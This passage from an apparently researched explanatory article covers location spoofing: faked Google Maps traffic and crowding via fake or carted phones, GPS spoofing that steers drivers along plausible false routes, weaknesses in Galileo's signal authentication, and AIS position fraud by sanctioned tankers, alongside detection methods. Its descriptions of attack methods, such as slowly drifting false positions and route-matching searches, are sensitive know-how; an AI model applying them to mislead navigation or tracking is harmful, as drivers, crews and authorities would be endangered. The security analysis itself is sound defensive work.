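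Weckert and the Flex organizers both had to put real phones in the right place. Cihan Eryonucu and Panos Papadimitratos of KTH removed that requirement in *Sybil-Based Attacks on Google Maps* (2022), which covers both traffic and crowding. Papadimitratos also worked with Söderhäll and colleagues on the later simulation of Ingolstadt. Their paper lists the 2022 work among the attacks that misled a commercial service's traffic estimate without any device in the area.

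The attacker runs many accounts on emulated phones or uses a script to alter location data between the app and the server, much as the two Waze groups did. Strict attestation could catch emulated phones, but it would not have flagged the real phones in the handcart.

*ARGUS*, a later paper by Eryonucu, proposes another way to expose such phones. New users would submit a 24-hour record of their phone's battery, with occasional readings of its level, temperature, charging and internet status. A real phone drains and recharges in a pattern that depends on its owner's day. The system compares the records and groups those that are suspiciously alike, since an attacker might copy one genuine record and add some noise. A neural network then looks for artificial records that the grouping missed.

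This would probably not have stopped the handcart. The borrowed phones had been used by different people, so their batteries would have had different histories. The rented ones might have looked more alike if the rental firms had stored them together. But the check takes place at registration, and a phone that passes can go into a cart the next day. Eryonucu and Papadimitratos, in *Detecting Mobile Crowdsensing Sybil Attackers via Presence Verification*, propose a collaborative scheme for verifying a phone's position instead. That would catch a phone that falsely claims to be on a road, but not Weckert's phones, which were on the road.

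Crowding may be easier to fake than traffic. Google estimates popular times, waiting times and visit lengths from users who have opted in to its Location History setting. It combines the live figures for shops, restaurants, parks and other places to decide which areas to label as busy. A small restaurant may have only a handful of contributing phones inside at any moment, so a few fake ones could make it look full.

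The Pentagon Pizza Report and similar trackers use these figures to follow activity at pizza places near the Pentagon, on the theory that a busy evening means officials are working late on a crisis. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *What is the Pentagon Pizza Index?*, the owner of 43 Domino's restaurants in the Washington area reported a record order from the CIA on August 1, 1990, hours before Iraq invaded Kuwait. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Google Maps activity rose at four pizza places near the Pentagon.

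This is a weak indicator. A few busy evenings that coincided with crises prove little without a count of the busy evenings when nothing happened. Suppose the restaurants are unusually busy one night in twenty, or about 18 nights a year. If a real crisis falls on one of those nights, the other 17 are false alarms, and a big football game could easily cause one. A Pentagon spokesperson told Newsweek that the tracker's posts did "not align with the events," and added that the building has plenty of pizza inside, as well as sushi, sandwiches and donuts.

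Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, joked on Fox News that he had thought of ordering lots of pizza on random nights "just to throw everybody off." There is no sign that he did. It might not have worked well, because Google's figures come from phones at the restaurant, not from orders, and a large delivery might bring in only an extra driver or two. Sending a few dozen staff there with phones in their pockets would work better. Anyone who knows that strangers are watching a by-product of their work has a reason to fake it, and restaurant crowd data would be easy to fake.

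### Checking phones against street cameras

A jam faked with phones leaves the street empty, which a camera can show. *Digital Eyes on the Road*, a 2026 Columbia University paper by Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues, proposes checking reported congestion against a city's traffic cameras. It argues that defenses based on phone reports all rely on data that the attacker can shape. To defeat a camera as well, the attacker would have to break into it or put real vehicles on the street.

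The researchers used public cameras in Manhattan, which produce small images of 352 by 240 pixels. Software counts the vehicles in view every 15 seconds but does not measure their speed. The phone-based traffic data came from the navigation company TomTom, which gives the current speed on each stretch of road as a fraction of its speed when clear. The researchers averaged this fraction over the roads within 0.01 miles (16 meters) of each camera and subtracted the average from 1 to get a congestion score, which is 0 on a clear road and 0.8 when traffic moves at a fifth of its clear-road speed.

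Detection works in four steps:

1. The system learns how the congestion score and the vehicle count normally go together at each camera.
2. It calculates *z*, the amount by which reported congestion exceeds what the vehicle count would support, scaled to the usual variation at that camera.
3. It subtracts an allowance for noise, *k*, and sets any negative result to zero. This gives *u* = max(0, *z* − *k*).
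4. It adds up *u* over a recent window of time and divides the sum by a threshold for that camera, *h*. A score above 1.2 triggers an alarm.

For example, let *k* be 0.5 and *h* be 4. Six readings in a row with a *z* of 1.5 contribute 1 each, so the score is 6/4 = 1.5, which triggers an alarm. A single glitch with a *z* of 3 contributes 2.5, so the score is about 0.6, which does not. The method can therefore detect a persistent mismatch without raising an alarm at every brief one.

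The team tested it on data from April 21 to 29, 2025. From 00:00 on April 26, they added a fixed amount to the congestion score and left the camera counts unchanged. The table shows how many cameras raised an alarm. The middle column converts each addition to a speed on a street where traffic normally flows at 50 km/h.

| Added to congestion score | Drop in reported speed | Cameras that raised an alarm |
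|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 km/h | 18.8% |
| 0.05 | 2.5 km/h | 91.5% |
| 0.10 | 5 km/h | about 99% |

The distortions in the table are small. A fake jam that cut the reported speed from 50 to 10 km/h would add 0.8, so it should be much easier to detect than any of them.

But the simulated attack also lasted much longer than a real one might. It ran to the end of the data, so the detector had up to four days to raise an alarm. Tavori and colleagues estimate that Weckert's cart needed about an hour to produce its jam. Larger distortions triggered the alarm sooner, but the percentages don't show whether it would have come before a short attack ended. The camera counts are noisy, and the longer the system averages them to get a stable signal, the more slowly it reacts.

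The percentages also exclude 42 of the group's original 265 cameras, whose feeds kept cutting out or behaved so erratically that they could raise alarms with no attack. The 91.5% is therefore about 204 of the remaining 223 cameras, or 77% of the original 265. The group also created the fake congestion only by adding a number to TomTom's figures. An attacker with fake phones would first have to get the false speeds through TomTom's processing, and those speeds would probably rise and fall as honest drivers came and went.

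For streets without a working camera, the researchers suggest checking nearby cameras. If the phone data show a jam but none of the nearby cameras shows an unusually busy street, the system flags the jam as suspicious. They tested this by treating each camera in turn as missing. At the median location, 96.68% of the busy periods recorded by the missing camera also showed up on at least one of the five nearest cameras, in the same period or the one before. The mean across locations was about 91%. Agreement was worse near bridges and tunnels, where the traffic comes from another borough.

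High agreement means that the system would rarely mistake a real jam for a fake. It does not show how often the system would catch a fake, because the neighbors may be busy for unrelated reasons. The camera at Fifth Avenue and 57th Street recorded 580 busy five-minute periods over nine days, a little more than a fifth of the time. If each of its five neighbors were busy a fifth of the time purely at random, at least one of them would be busy 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and a fake jam on the avenue would look genuine in about two cases out of three. Real traffic is not random, and at rush hour a fake would pass even more often, since most of the neighbors would be busy at once.

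The camera check could help detect the handcart trick because it counts vehicles, whether or not the phones are genuine. On Weckert's street, it would have found few vehicles or none. But the roads where a single slow phone is enough to fake a jam, such as the rural Texas roads in the Waze experiments, are also the least likely to have a camera.

Cities without cameras could compare the map with another source, but Tavori and colleagues warn that this source has to be independent. Another navigation app would be a poor choice if it gets its speeds from the same phones.

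## False satellite positions that lead a driver to the wrong place

A genuine phone running the genuine app can still report the wrong position if its receiver picks up false satellite signals. Unlike a fake traffic jam, which distorts the navigator's estimate of road conditions, these signals distort its estimate of where the car is. The navigator then gives directions that would be correct only if the car were at the false position.

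### How a receiver works out its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts a message that gives its orbit and the time on its atomic clock. The receiver also measures how long the signal took to arrive. These are the two main inputs to a position, as the European Space Agency explains in ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026). Multiplying the travel time by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite, plus an error from the receiver's own cheap clock:

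measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

The receiver solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. Light travels 300 meters in a microsecond, so an attacker can shift the computed position by 200 meters, about two city blocks, without changing any arrival time by more than 0.7 microseconds.

Civil GPS signals have long been easy to imitate because their format is public and neither the message nor the code receivers use to measure distance is encrypted. Real signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a small nearby transmitter can overpower them. The US military has its own encrypted code, but civil receivers can't use it.

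Jamming also overpowers the real signals, but only with noise. ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) covers a yearly exercise in which Norwegian authorities deliberately attack receivers. It reports that jamming makes the blue dot on a phone's map turn grey and disappear, while spoofing leaves the dot visible but in the wrong place. A driver can therefore tell that something is wrong during jamming, but may not notice spoofing.

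### Two blocks too far north

Suppose a city's streets form a grid. A driver at (0,0) is going to (3,4), which is three blocks east and four blocks north. An attacker makes the receiver report (0,2), two blocks too far north. From there, the correct route is two blocks north, then three east. The driver follows it and ends at (3,2), while the screen shows arrival at (3,4).

If the position error stays the same throughout the trip, the driver ends up at the destination minus the error. With a destination of (3,4) and an error of (0,2), the driver ends up at (3,2). An attacker who knows the destination can therefore choose where the driver ends up. For example, an error of (2,1) would send the driver to (1,3).

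Leading a driver to the wrong place with false satellite positions is much harder on real streets. If no road leads east from (0,2), the driver will hear an instruction to turn right into a building.

### Finding false directions that fit real roads

Earlier attacks on road navigation mostly used random false positions, which soon led to impossible instructions such as a left turn in the middle of a highway. Ships and drones were easier targets because they have no roads to follow. In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018) looked for false positions that would produce only instructions a driver could carry out.

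Their attacker knows where the car is and roughly where it is going. The guess about the destination can be quite poor, because routes to nearby places tend to start the same way. Even when it was off by up to a kilometer, the median overlap between the predicted route and the real one was half. The search then has three steps:

1. It lists junctions within 400 meters of the car as possible false positions. The researchers chose this limit because errors of that size are common in ordinary driving.
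2. For each one, it finds the route that the navigator would give from there to the destination.
3. It explores the real roads from the car's true position, and keeps only paths with the same sequence of turns and stretches of similar length.

A stretch of the false route counts as similar if its length is within 20% of the length of the matching stretch on the real route. The false position can then move slightly faster or slower than the car so that both reach each turn at the same time. Without this tolerance, the search would find few matches outside a perfect street grid.

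The researchers ran the search on 600 recorded taxi trips, half in Manhattan and half in Boston. It found at least one workable wrong route for every trip, and 335 per trip on average. Allowing a second shift later in the trip raised the average to 3,507. (The paper's introduction gives 1,547, but it is unclear which version of the search this refers to.) For 599 of the trips, at least one route would have sent the driver the wrong way down a road.

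Steering a driver to a particular place was harder. The researchers divided the area around each trip into squares 500 meters wide and counted how many a false route could pass through. In Manhattan, the median was about 70% of the squares within 500 meters of the original route, 47% within a kilometer and 20% within two kilometers. They suggest that an attacker who would accept any of three targets, each with a 20% chance of being reachable, would have a 48.8% chance of reaching at least one. But that assumes the three chances are independent, and those for nearby squares probably aren't.

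All these figures count routes that fit on a map, assuming the driver obeys every instruction. Two of the researchers also tried the attack on their own car in China, with a permit from the local radio authority. They drove after midnight in a quiet suburb and kept the signal too weak to affect other vehicles. Google Maps gave the false directions in time on both drives, which ended 2.1 and 2.5 kilometers from the original destination. On one drive, the false position was still on the original route, so the app didn't announce that it was recalculating. The same would happen in the grid example if the original route began by going north, because that route would pass through (0,2).

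The driver in these tests knew about the attack, so the tests show that it could fool the phone and the app, but they don't show whether it could fool a person.

### Thirty-eight drivers out of forty

To test people safely, Zeng and colleagues used a driving simulator with a map of Budapest, a city their participants didn't know. They recruited 20 people in the United States and 20 in China, and told them the study was about the software's usability. Each participant delivered a package while following Google Maps on a real phone, which received false positions from the researchers' server. The false route included a highway, while the correct one used only local roads, so participants had a discrepancy they could notice.

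Participants made the same delivery up to four times, starting on a rainy night and ending on a clear day, when the surroundings were easiest to see. Thirty-eight of them followed the directions to the wrong place every time. Of the two who noticed, one realized on the first drive that he was on a highway while the map showed a local road. On the second drive, the other saw a gas station that wasn't on the map, then checked the street signs.

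Almost all the drivers noticed that the phone lost its signal for about 30 seconds when the attack began, but they kept driving and trusted the directions once the signal returned. In interviews, 95% said they had experienced GPS faults before. Drivers had learned from such faults to ignore a lost signal, which was one of the few warnings they got during the attack.

The 95% success rate probably overstates the danger on a real road. With 40 participants, statistical uncertainty alone puts the rate anywhere from roughly 84% to 99%. Participants steered with a keyboard and mouse, and one remarked that in a simulator you are "afraid of nothing." They all drove the same route, in a city with Hungarian street names that would be hard to compare with a spoken instruction, and they had no reason to care where the package went. But half of them had a computer science background, so they may have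 been more alert to the possibility of false positions than most drivers.

The attack also depends on the driver needing directions, since a commuter on the way home would probably notice a wrong turn at once. On a scale from 1 to 10, the American participants rated their use of GPS at 7.85 in unfamiliar places and 4.55 in familiar ones. The Chinese participants rated theirs at 10 and 3.93, respectively.

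### What gives a false position away

In the grid example, the error of two blocks appears suddenly and then stays constant. Some checks can detect only the sudden jump:

| Check | When the position jumps two blocks | While it stays two blocks off |
|---|---|---|
| Motion sensors | The car can't have moved 200 meters in an instant | No mismatch |
| Camera that recognizes turns and stops | Little or no mismatch, as the car is still heading north | No mismatch |
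| Driver or camera that reads street signs | Wrong street | Wrong street |

After the jump, the car and its false position travel at the same speed and turn at the same time. Motion sensors measure changes in speed and direction, so they can't reveal a constant error in position.

An attacker could also avoid the jump by letting the error grow slowly. A false position that moves 20% faster than the car gains two blocks over a kilometer of driving. At 1% faster, the same gain takes 20 kilometers. Accurate motion sensors force an attacker to build the error slowly, but the sensors' errors add up over time, so on a long trip a slow attack can look like normal sensor drift. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes many small shifts in one direction as much harder to detect than a single large one.

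To detect false satellite positions, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compare the movement implied by the satellites with the movement measured on board, and train a neural network on how the difference changes. The method was fast in one dataset, detecting each transition from normal driving to an attack within four readings, but there were only two such transitions.

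Even a large position error can go undetected if the false route has the same shape as the real one. In *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems*, Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir (2018) studied the case where the driver is the attacker and wants to deceive whoever is tracking the vehicle. Their algorithms find places the driver could reach while the tracker shows a plausible trip elsewhere, with turns and curves that match what the motion sensors record. They tested the algorithms on real and simulated drives in more than ten cities. Cargo companies have reason to worry about false tracking. Spoofing played a part in a highway theft of $1 million worth of tequila, according to The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*.

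Street signs are a better check than motion sensors because they show where the car is, not only how it moved. Zeng and colleagues recommended that software compare signs and landmarks with a digital map, much as the two alert participants did. An attacker can't easily replace every sign along a road. But the software needs an up-to-date map and a clear view, and bad light or weather can make the comparison unreliable.

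Receivers can also check which direction signals come from. Real signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while false ones from a single transmitter all come from the same direction. This check requires several antennas, which phones and many cars don't have.

### Cars that drive themselves

A self-driving car has more sensors than a phone but no driver to read the signs. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues report that satellite spoofing has made automated vehicles leave the road in research experiments. They add that attackers can often place a false position only to within meters, and that combining satellite data with cameras, lidar and motion sensors reduces the effect.

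Combining sensors does not always prevent an attack. A 2020 attack called FusionRipper exploited timing weaknesses in such a system without triggering its internal checks, according to Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*. They propose a separate check with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text. The model uses the front camera and the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turning to describe what the car is doing, such as turning right. If the satellite positions imply something else, the system raises an alarm.

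Aldeen and colleagues recorded real drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and altered the satellite data afterwards. The false position turned the opposite way from the car, froze while the car kept moving, or drifted while the car was standing still. Models not trained for the task scored 23% to 32% on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The trained versions scored 94% to 95%. They caught every wrong turn and every false movement of a stationary car, and classified 88% to 93% of the frozen positions correctly. The system ran the model only when the sensors indicated a change of maneuver, about 14% of the time, to save computing time.

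But this would not stop the 2018 attack, because Zeng and colleagues chose false routes so that every turn would match a real one. In the grid example, the car and its false position both go north and then turn right, so the detector finds no mismatch. Aldeen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover attacks that leave the maneuvers unchanged. To detect those, a car would still need to recognize that it was on the wrong street.

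### Signed satellite messages

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, now lets receivers check that a navigation message is genuine. The service is called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication, or OSNMA. Receivers don't have to store a secret key, which someone could extract. Instead, the satellites reveal each key after they have used it:

1. A satellite broadcasts its message. It also sends a short tag, which it computes from the message and a key that is still secret.
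2. Later, it broadcasts the key.
3. The receiver computes the tag again from the message it stored. If the two tags match, nobody has altered the message.
4. The receiver also checks that the key belongs to a chain whose starting point carries Galileo's digital signature.

Galileo's OSNMA tags are 40 bits long (Simon, 2026, *OSNMA definition, status and future developments*), so a random guess has about a one in a trillion chance of being right. Once a key is public, anyone can use it to make valid tags, but a receiver that knows the time will reject them as too late. If the receiver's clock is far enough behind, it may treat a published key as still secret. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) exploits this weakness.

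Galileo's OSNMA service has been operational since July 24, 2025. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must have a tachograph, a device that records driving times, that supports OSNMA (European GNSS Service Centre, *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA*, 2026). Many other receivers need only a software update to use the service (ESA, *Galileo vs. spoofing*, 2026). OSNMA currently authenticates only Galileo's own messages, but there are plans to include GPS messages.

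OSNMA authenticates a Galileo message but not the signal's travel time, which the receiver also uses to compute its position. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) explains that an attacker can retransmit a genuine message with false timing. The authentication tags still match, but the receiver computes the wrong position. Receivers have some defense because many OSNMA bits are unpredictable, so an attacker can't send them correctly before receiving them. *Detection of Replay Attacks to GNSS based on Partial Correlations* (2020) tests ways to detect the traces this leaves in the signal.

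Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service guards against faked signal timing by encrypting the code that receivers use to measure distance. An attacker who doesn't know the code can't generate it with a different arrival time. On September 16, 2026, five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to compute their positions for the first time. ESA expects the service to go through validation in 2027.

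The United States is testing a similar idea called Chimera, which authenticates the orbit data and the distance measurement together, according to an Air Force Research Laboratory fact sheet (AFRL, 2019). AFCEA's *Experimental Satellite Brings Lab Into GEO* reports that the laboratory's experimental satellite, NTS-3, reached orbit in August 2025, with about 100 experiments, including Chimera, planned for the following year. The laboratory does not seem to have published any Chimera results yet. Before the launch, the Space Force was still considering how to use the satellite's technology in future GPS satellites, according to *Launch delays hamper near-term impact of GPS experimentation program* (Albon, 2025).

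Encryption doesn't stop an attacker from capturing the complete signal in one place and rebroadcasting it in another, because the attacker doesn't need to understand the code. If the attacker uses a simple relay, the receiver computes the position of the antenna that captured the signal instead of its own. But the relayed signal arrives late, so a receiver with its own accurate clock may notice the delay.

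Authentication also doesn't guarantee that a receiver will have a position at all. Strong jamming can degrade OSNMA too, according to a Finnish paper described in RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026). And a receiver that correctly rejects a false signal may be unable to detect the real ones. The attacker then can't choose where the driver goes, but can still leave the driver without directions.

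## False ship positions

Ships find their position from the same satellite signals as cars, but they also broadcast it by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A false satellite signal can therefore mislead both a ship's crew and anyone tracking the ship. A crew that knows its true position can also deliberately broadcast a false one.

The International Maritime Organization requires AIS on passenger ships and on other ships of more than about 300 tons. The ship's transponder sends its identity, position, speed, course and some voyage details every few seconds or minutes. Kessler and Zorri write in *AIS Spoofing* that the identity is a nine-digit number, which generally includes a country code. Nearby ships and coastal stations receive the messages directly, and satellites pick them up far out at sea. Ordinary AIS messages carry no digital signature, so a receiver can't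 check who sent one or whether the position is true.

AIS was meant to prevent collisions, but regulators now also use it to monitor ships, as Global Fishing Watch explains. Insurers and ports check it for signs of sanctions evasion, and commodity analysts use it to follow oil shipments. Shipowners seem to assume that armed forces watch it too. FleetLeaks' *Middle Eastern Oil Producers Flip Script on Iran* (2026) describes how the supertanker Kiku switched off its transponder near Dubai in July 2026. Oil companies had begun sending tankers through the Strait of Hormuz at night without AIS to avoid Iranian drones. One of these drones had hit the Kiku a month earlier but failed to explode.

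The same ship can have its position falsified by outside interference and also broadcast false positions itself. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) covers one tanker's track through 2025. On July 5, outside interference made the ship appear to circle at an Iranian oil terminal for 33 minutes. Over the next four days, the ship broadcast false positions in the Persian Gulf, very probably on purpose. It seems to have done so again for six weeks at the end of the year, off the north coast of South America.

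### Thirty-one zones of impossible movement

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for ships that outside interference had misled. The team, from Georgia Tech, used a commercial AIS feed covering more than 367,000 ships between late November 2024 and early February 2025. The feed shows only where ships said they were, so the team had to infer interference from the way they appeared to move:

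1. A Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, predicts each ship's next position on the assumption that it keeps its speed and direction.
2. The program flags a position if it is more than 5 km from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots, or is on land. Large commercial ships normally travel at well under 30 knots.
3. If at least 70% of a ship's positions in a 30-minute window are suspicious, the program records an episode. The episode ends after two hours without a suspicious position.
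4. For each episode, the program draws a line from the last good position before it to the first good one after it. It marks a zone where lines from different ships cross close together, and drops ships whose episodes never overlap with anyone else's.

The last step separates ships misled by false GPS signals from ships whose crews falsified their own positions. A transmitter that overpowers GPS affects every receiver within range, whereas a falsified position affects only one ship.

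The program found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, with a median length of 40 minutes, and grouped them into 31 zones. Outside reports support a finding of spoofing in 13 of the zones. Another nine have a distinctive pattern, such as many ships jumping along parallel lines, but no outside confirmation. The researchers count both groups when they say at least 22 zones show strong evidence of spoofing, and they call the evidence for the remaining nine suggestive.

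The table shows how many ships were affected in some of these areas. The strict count includes only ships that meet the 70% rule, while the loose count includes any ship with at least one suspicious position.

| Area | Strict count | Loose count | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea | 902 | 2,297 | Yes |
| Israel and the Red Sea | 58 | 1,002 | Yes |
| Gulf of Mexico | 13 | 1,196 | No |
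| Panama Canal | 9 | 559 | No |
| Canary Islands | 7 | 403 | No |

The evidence for the nine unconfirmed zones is weaker than the word "strong" suggests, so thirteen is the safer count. On December 31, almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico appeared to jump due north, south, east or west, some of them across thousands of kilometers. The Panama event was on January 31, and the Canary Islands had a sharp peak on December 31. All three fell on the last day of a month, which may be a coincidence but could also be the result of a date-related fault in the equipment or the data. Raymaker and colleagues also found the Gulf event in public US data, which makes an error by their supplier less likely, but a fault in the receivers could appear in both feeds. Another of the nine, off Norway, had an irregular pattern and a single short burst of activity, so it seems to fit the paper's description of a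 suggestive zone better.

The true number of affected places could still be higher than 31. The method misses position errors under 5 km, episodes shorter than half an hour and anything that affects only one ship. Nobody has a list of real spoofing events to compare with, so the method's rates of misses and false alarms are unknown. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, it flagged fewer than 1% of ships, often because several ships were using the same identity number.

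### The Red Sea before the MSC Antonia ran aground

On May 10, 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea, where it stayed for more than five weeks. Its AIS track had jumped from its real route onto a long straight line.

The Georgia Tech team found the same line in its data from that January. On January 21, the cargo ship Charmous appeared to shift onto a straight track off Port Sudan, and at least 11 other ships within 50 km showed the same displacement at overlapping times. The false tracks had the same latitude as the MSC Antonia's to the fifth decimal place, which is a match to within about a meter. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the two events had different sources. (The paper puts them five months apart, but January 21 to May 10 is less than four.)

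There is good evidence that the ship's satellite position was false. The day before the grounding, a British maritime security office warned of GPS interference in the Red Sea, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. The site also published an analysis in which the tracking company Pole Star attributes the stray positions to likely interference.

The evidence that this caused the grounding is less direct. Raymaker and colleagues call the accident "attributed" to spoofing, but several of the reports they cite describe spoofing only as suspected or likely. A crew can run aground because it believes a false position, because it notices the fault and makes a mistake while navigating by other means, or for unrelated reasons. To find out which happened, investigators would need the ship's voyage recorder and the crew's account of what they were relying on, and the paper cites neither. False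 positions are a plausible cause because depths change quickly near shore and large ships are slow to maneuver (Georgia Tech, 2026). They are probably the best explanation, but this has not been established.

Even if spoofing caused the accident, nobody seems to have deliberately steered the MSC Antonia onto the reef or shoal where it stopped. The same false line had appeared on a dozen ships in January, so the signal was probably covering an area rather than targeting one ship, perhaps to protect the area from drones. Similar signals near Gaza made ships appear at an airport in Jordan, a position no navigator would believe. A British tanker that Iran seized in 2019 is a more plausible case of steering. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reported at the time that Iran had "likely" spoofed it.

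### A tanker in two places

On August 27, 2026, the Russian oil tanker Pirop appeared at the same time near the Bosporus, the strait that leads out of the Black Sea, and about 800 km away along the Turkish coast. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Dodge Drones and Sanctions* (2026), which summarizes an investigation reported by the Financial Times, gives a likely explanation. Turkey requires ships in the strait to broadcast their positions, so some tankers briefly switched on their real AIS signal there but left a second, false one running.

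Investigators from Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London found that at least 12 sanctioned tankers used identical devices to send false positions. Six of them appeared in two places at once, according to h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026). The false coordinates never changed, although waves and currents normally move even an anchored ship a little. They had all frozen at 08:13 UTC, which suggests that somebody organized the deception rather than that individual operators were careless.

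A tanker that switches off AIS to hide attracts attention. CIL's *Guide to Tracking Dark Fleet 2025* (2025), for example, shows maritime authorities how to use gaps in AIS to find suspicious ships. A tanker that trades in sanctioned oil still needs insurance and access to ports, so an unremarkable false track is safer than no track. The Hyperion, a sanctioned tanker in the Georgia Tech data, appeared at false inland positions near Vladivostok, while other ships on the same route did not. People in the port could see the ship, so the false positions could fool only distant observers.

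The researchers think the Black Sea tankers gave false positions to avoid drones as well as sanctions. Ukraine said in September 2026 that it had hit more than 300 Russian ships in 11 weeks, and many of the tankers also had nets and metal frames to protect them from drones.

There is no public evidence that this worked. The reports on the 12 tankers don't mention a drone sent to a false position, or a tanker that escaped inspection because the authorities looked in the wrong place. Outsiders would have trouble spotting such cases, since Ukraine has no reason to announce a wasted strike. A drone crew would probably want to see its target before attacking, so a false AIS position is more likely to waste a flight than to get another ship hit. The tanker that SkyTruth studied was intercepted even though it had broadcast false positions for six weeks, which is some evidence that the tactic didn't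 work.

### Ships that were never there

Others have broadcast false tracks for ships they don't control. In June 2021, AIS showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate, HNLMS Evertsen, leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa at night and sailing almost to the entrance of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. Live webcams showed both ships still in Odesa. The next month Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked with SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, described false tracks of nearly 100 warships from several navies and used satellite images to disprove some of them. Nobody has publicly shown who made the false tracks.

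No navy is known to have acted on one of these tracks, and navies have their own radar. But a false track might have made a real confrontation more likely or served as an excuse for one. HMS Defender did sail close to Crimea a few days after its false track, and Russia said it had fired warning shots.

AIS data can show ships that don't exist. Around November 21, 2026, a large Iranian oil tanker named Khat Shekan, Persian for "Line Breaker," appeared to sail through the Strait of Hormuz and past a US naval blockade. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reports that the monitoring group TankerTrackers called it fake within hours, and that satellite images showed no such ship. The fake stayed in the data after it was exposed. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that on November 23, a day after Euronews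 published *Tracker says Iranian tanker reported in Strait of Hormuz is fake* (2026), an Iranian tanker with no track record was still signaling that it had passed the blockade.

This took only one fake identity, unlike a fake jam on a busy road, because a blockade is supposed to stop every ship and even one getting through is news. President Trump said that week that any Iranian ship trying to break the blockade would end up "at the bottom of the sea." There is no report that the US Navy went looking for the Khat Shekan.

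### How to catch a false position

The simplest check is for impossible speed. *Understanding AIS Spoofing* (Lloyd's List Intelligence, 2026) describes how the tanker Shanaye Queen seemed to reach an anchorage at Karachi far too quickly in July 2023. Software can flag a jump like this at the next AIS message, often within seconds. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but misses short events. On January 29, 2026, at least seven ships near Long Beach, California, appeared to jump, one of them at over 100 knots. The largest jumps lasted only a few minutes, so the Georgia Tech method would probably have missed them. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reports that all the ships reached port and that the Coast Guard identified a GPS test as the likely cause.

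As with cars, an error that grows slowly is hard to detect. An error growing at 1 knot reaches 24 nautical miles in a day without triggering a speed check. The tracking filter doesn't catch it either, because it bases each prediction on earlier false positions. A crew that sees the drift may take it for wind or current and steer against it, which sends the real ship the other way. Srivastava, Srivastava and Vemuri (2026) cite earlier demonstrations in which attackers led ships off course this way without setting off an alarm. Attackers can therefore steer a ship, although the known incidents look more like disruption.

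Another check looks for one identity in two places, which is how the Pirop was detected. It works as soon as both messages reach the same database, but it doesn't reveal which position is real. Honest ships that share a number by mistake also trigger it. The check fails if the false signal is the only one, or if two ships trade identities. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Waters* (2026) describes tankers that meet a fishing boat and sail away under its identity, while the boat takes theirs. Each identity then still appears in only one place, and neither track has to show a jump in position.

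Analysts can also compare ships with each other. In June 2017, at least 20 ships in the Black Sea appeared to be at the same airport, 32 km inland, which one broken receiver could not explain (Ship Technology's *GPS Spoofing*). This method works well for finding area-wide interference, and it can be fairly quick. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a free public tool that maps possible spoofing, was updated daily. But the method misses a single ship that broadcasts a false position, and a group of ships doing so can look like they are affected by interference. Raymaker and colleagues guard against this by checking which ships are affected. Their zones contain ships from a median of 30 countries, which are very unlikely to have coordinated false reports. The 12 Black Sea tankers, by contrast, were all of one type and nearly all under the Russian flag.

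All of these checks use only AIS data, so a careful enough fake will pass them. An analyst quoted by Lloyd's List says sophisticated spoofing "can appear completely normal, even to the trained eye." The frozen coordinates of the Black Sea tankers, for instance, would have looked more natural with a few meters of random movement.

Satellite images provide separate evidence of a ship's position, and radar images are especially useful because they can show ships at night and through clouds. If AIS shows a tanker where radar shows empty water, the position is false. A ship that appears on radar without an AIS signal may be hiding. But analysts can rarely tell a ship's name from radar, which can also miss small boats and depends on a satellite passing over. Each of Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites repeats its track every 12 days, although overlapping passes cover many places more often. A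 tanker at 13 knots travels over 300 nautical miles in a day, so yesterday's image is little help in finding it now. Analysts can order a commercial image sooner if they already know where to look, as they did with the Khat Shekan.

The last check is to locate the transmitter by its radio signal. If two satellites receive the same AIS message 100 microseconds apart, one is 30 km farther from the ship than the other. That places the ship somewhere along a curve on the sea, and further measurements narrow its position to a small area. This works even if the coordinates in the message are false, because it depends only on where the signal comes from. Coastal stations can do a crude version of this check, since they normally receive AIS only from ships within several tens of kilometers. If a station near the Bosporus receives a message from a tanker that gives its position as 800 km away, that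 position is probably false, though unusual weather can sometimes carry radio signals much farther than normal.

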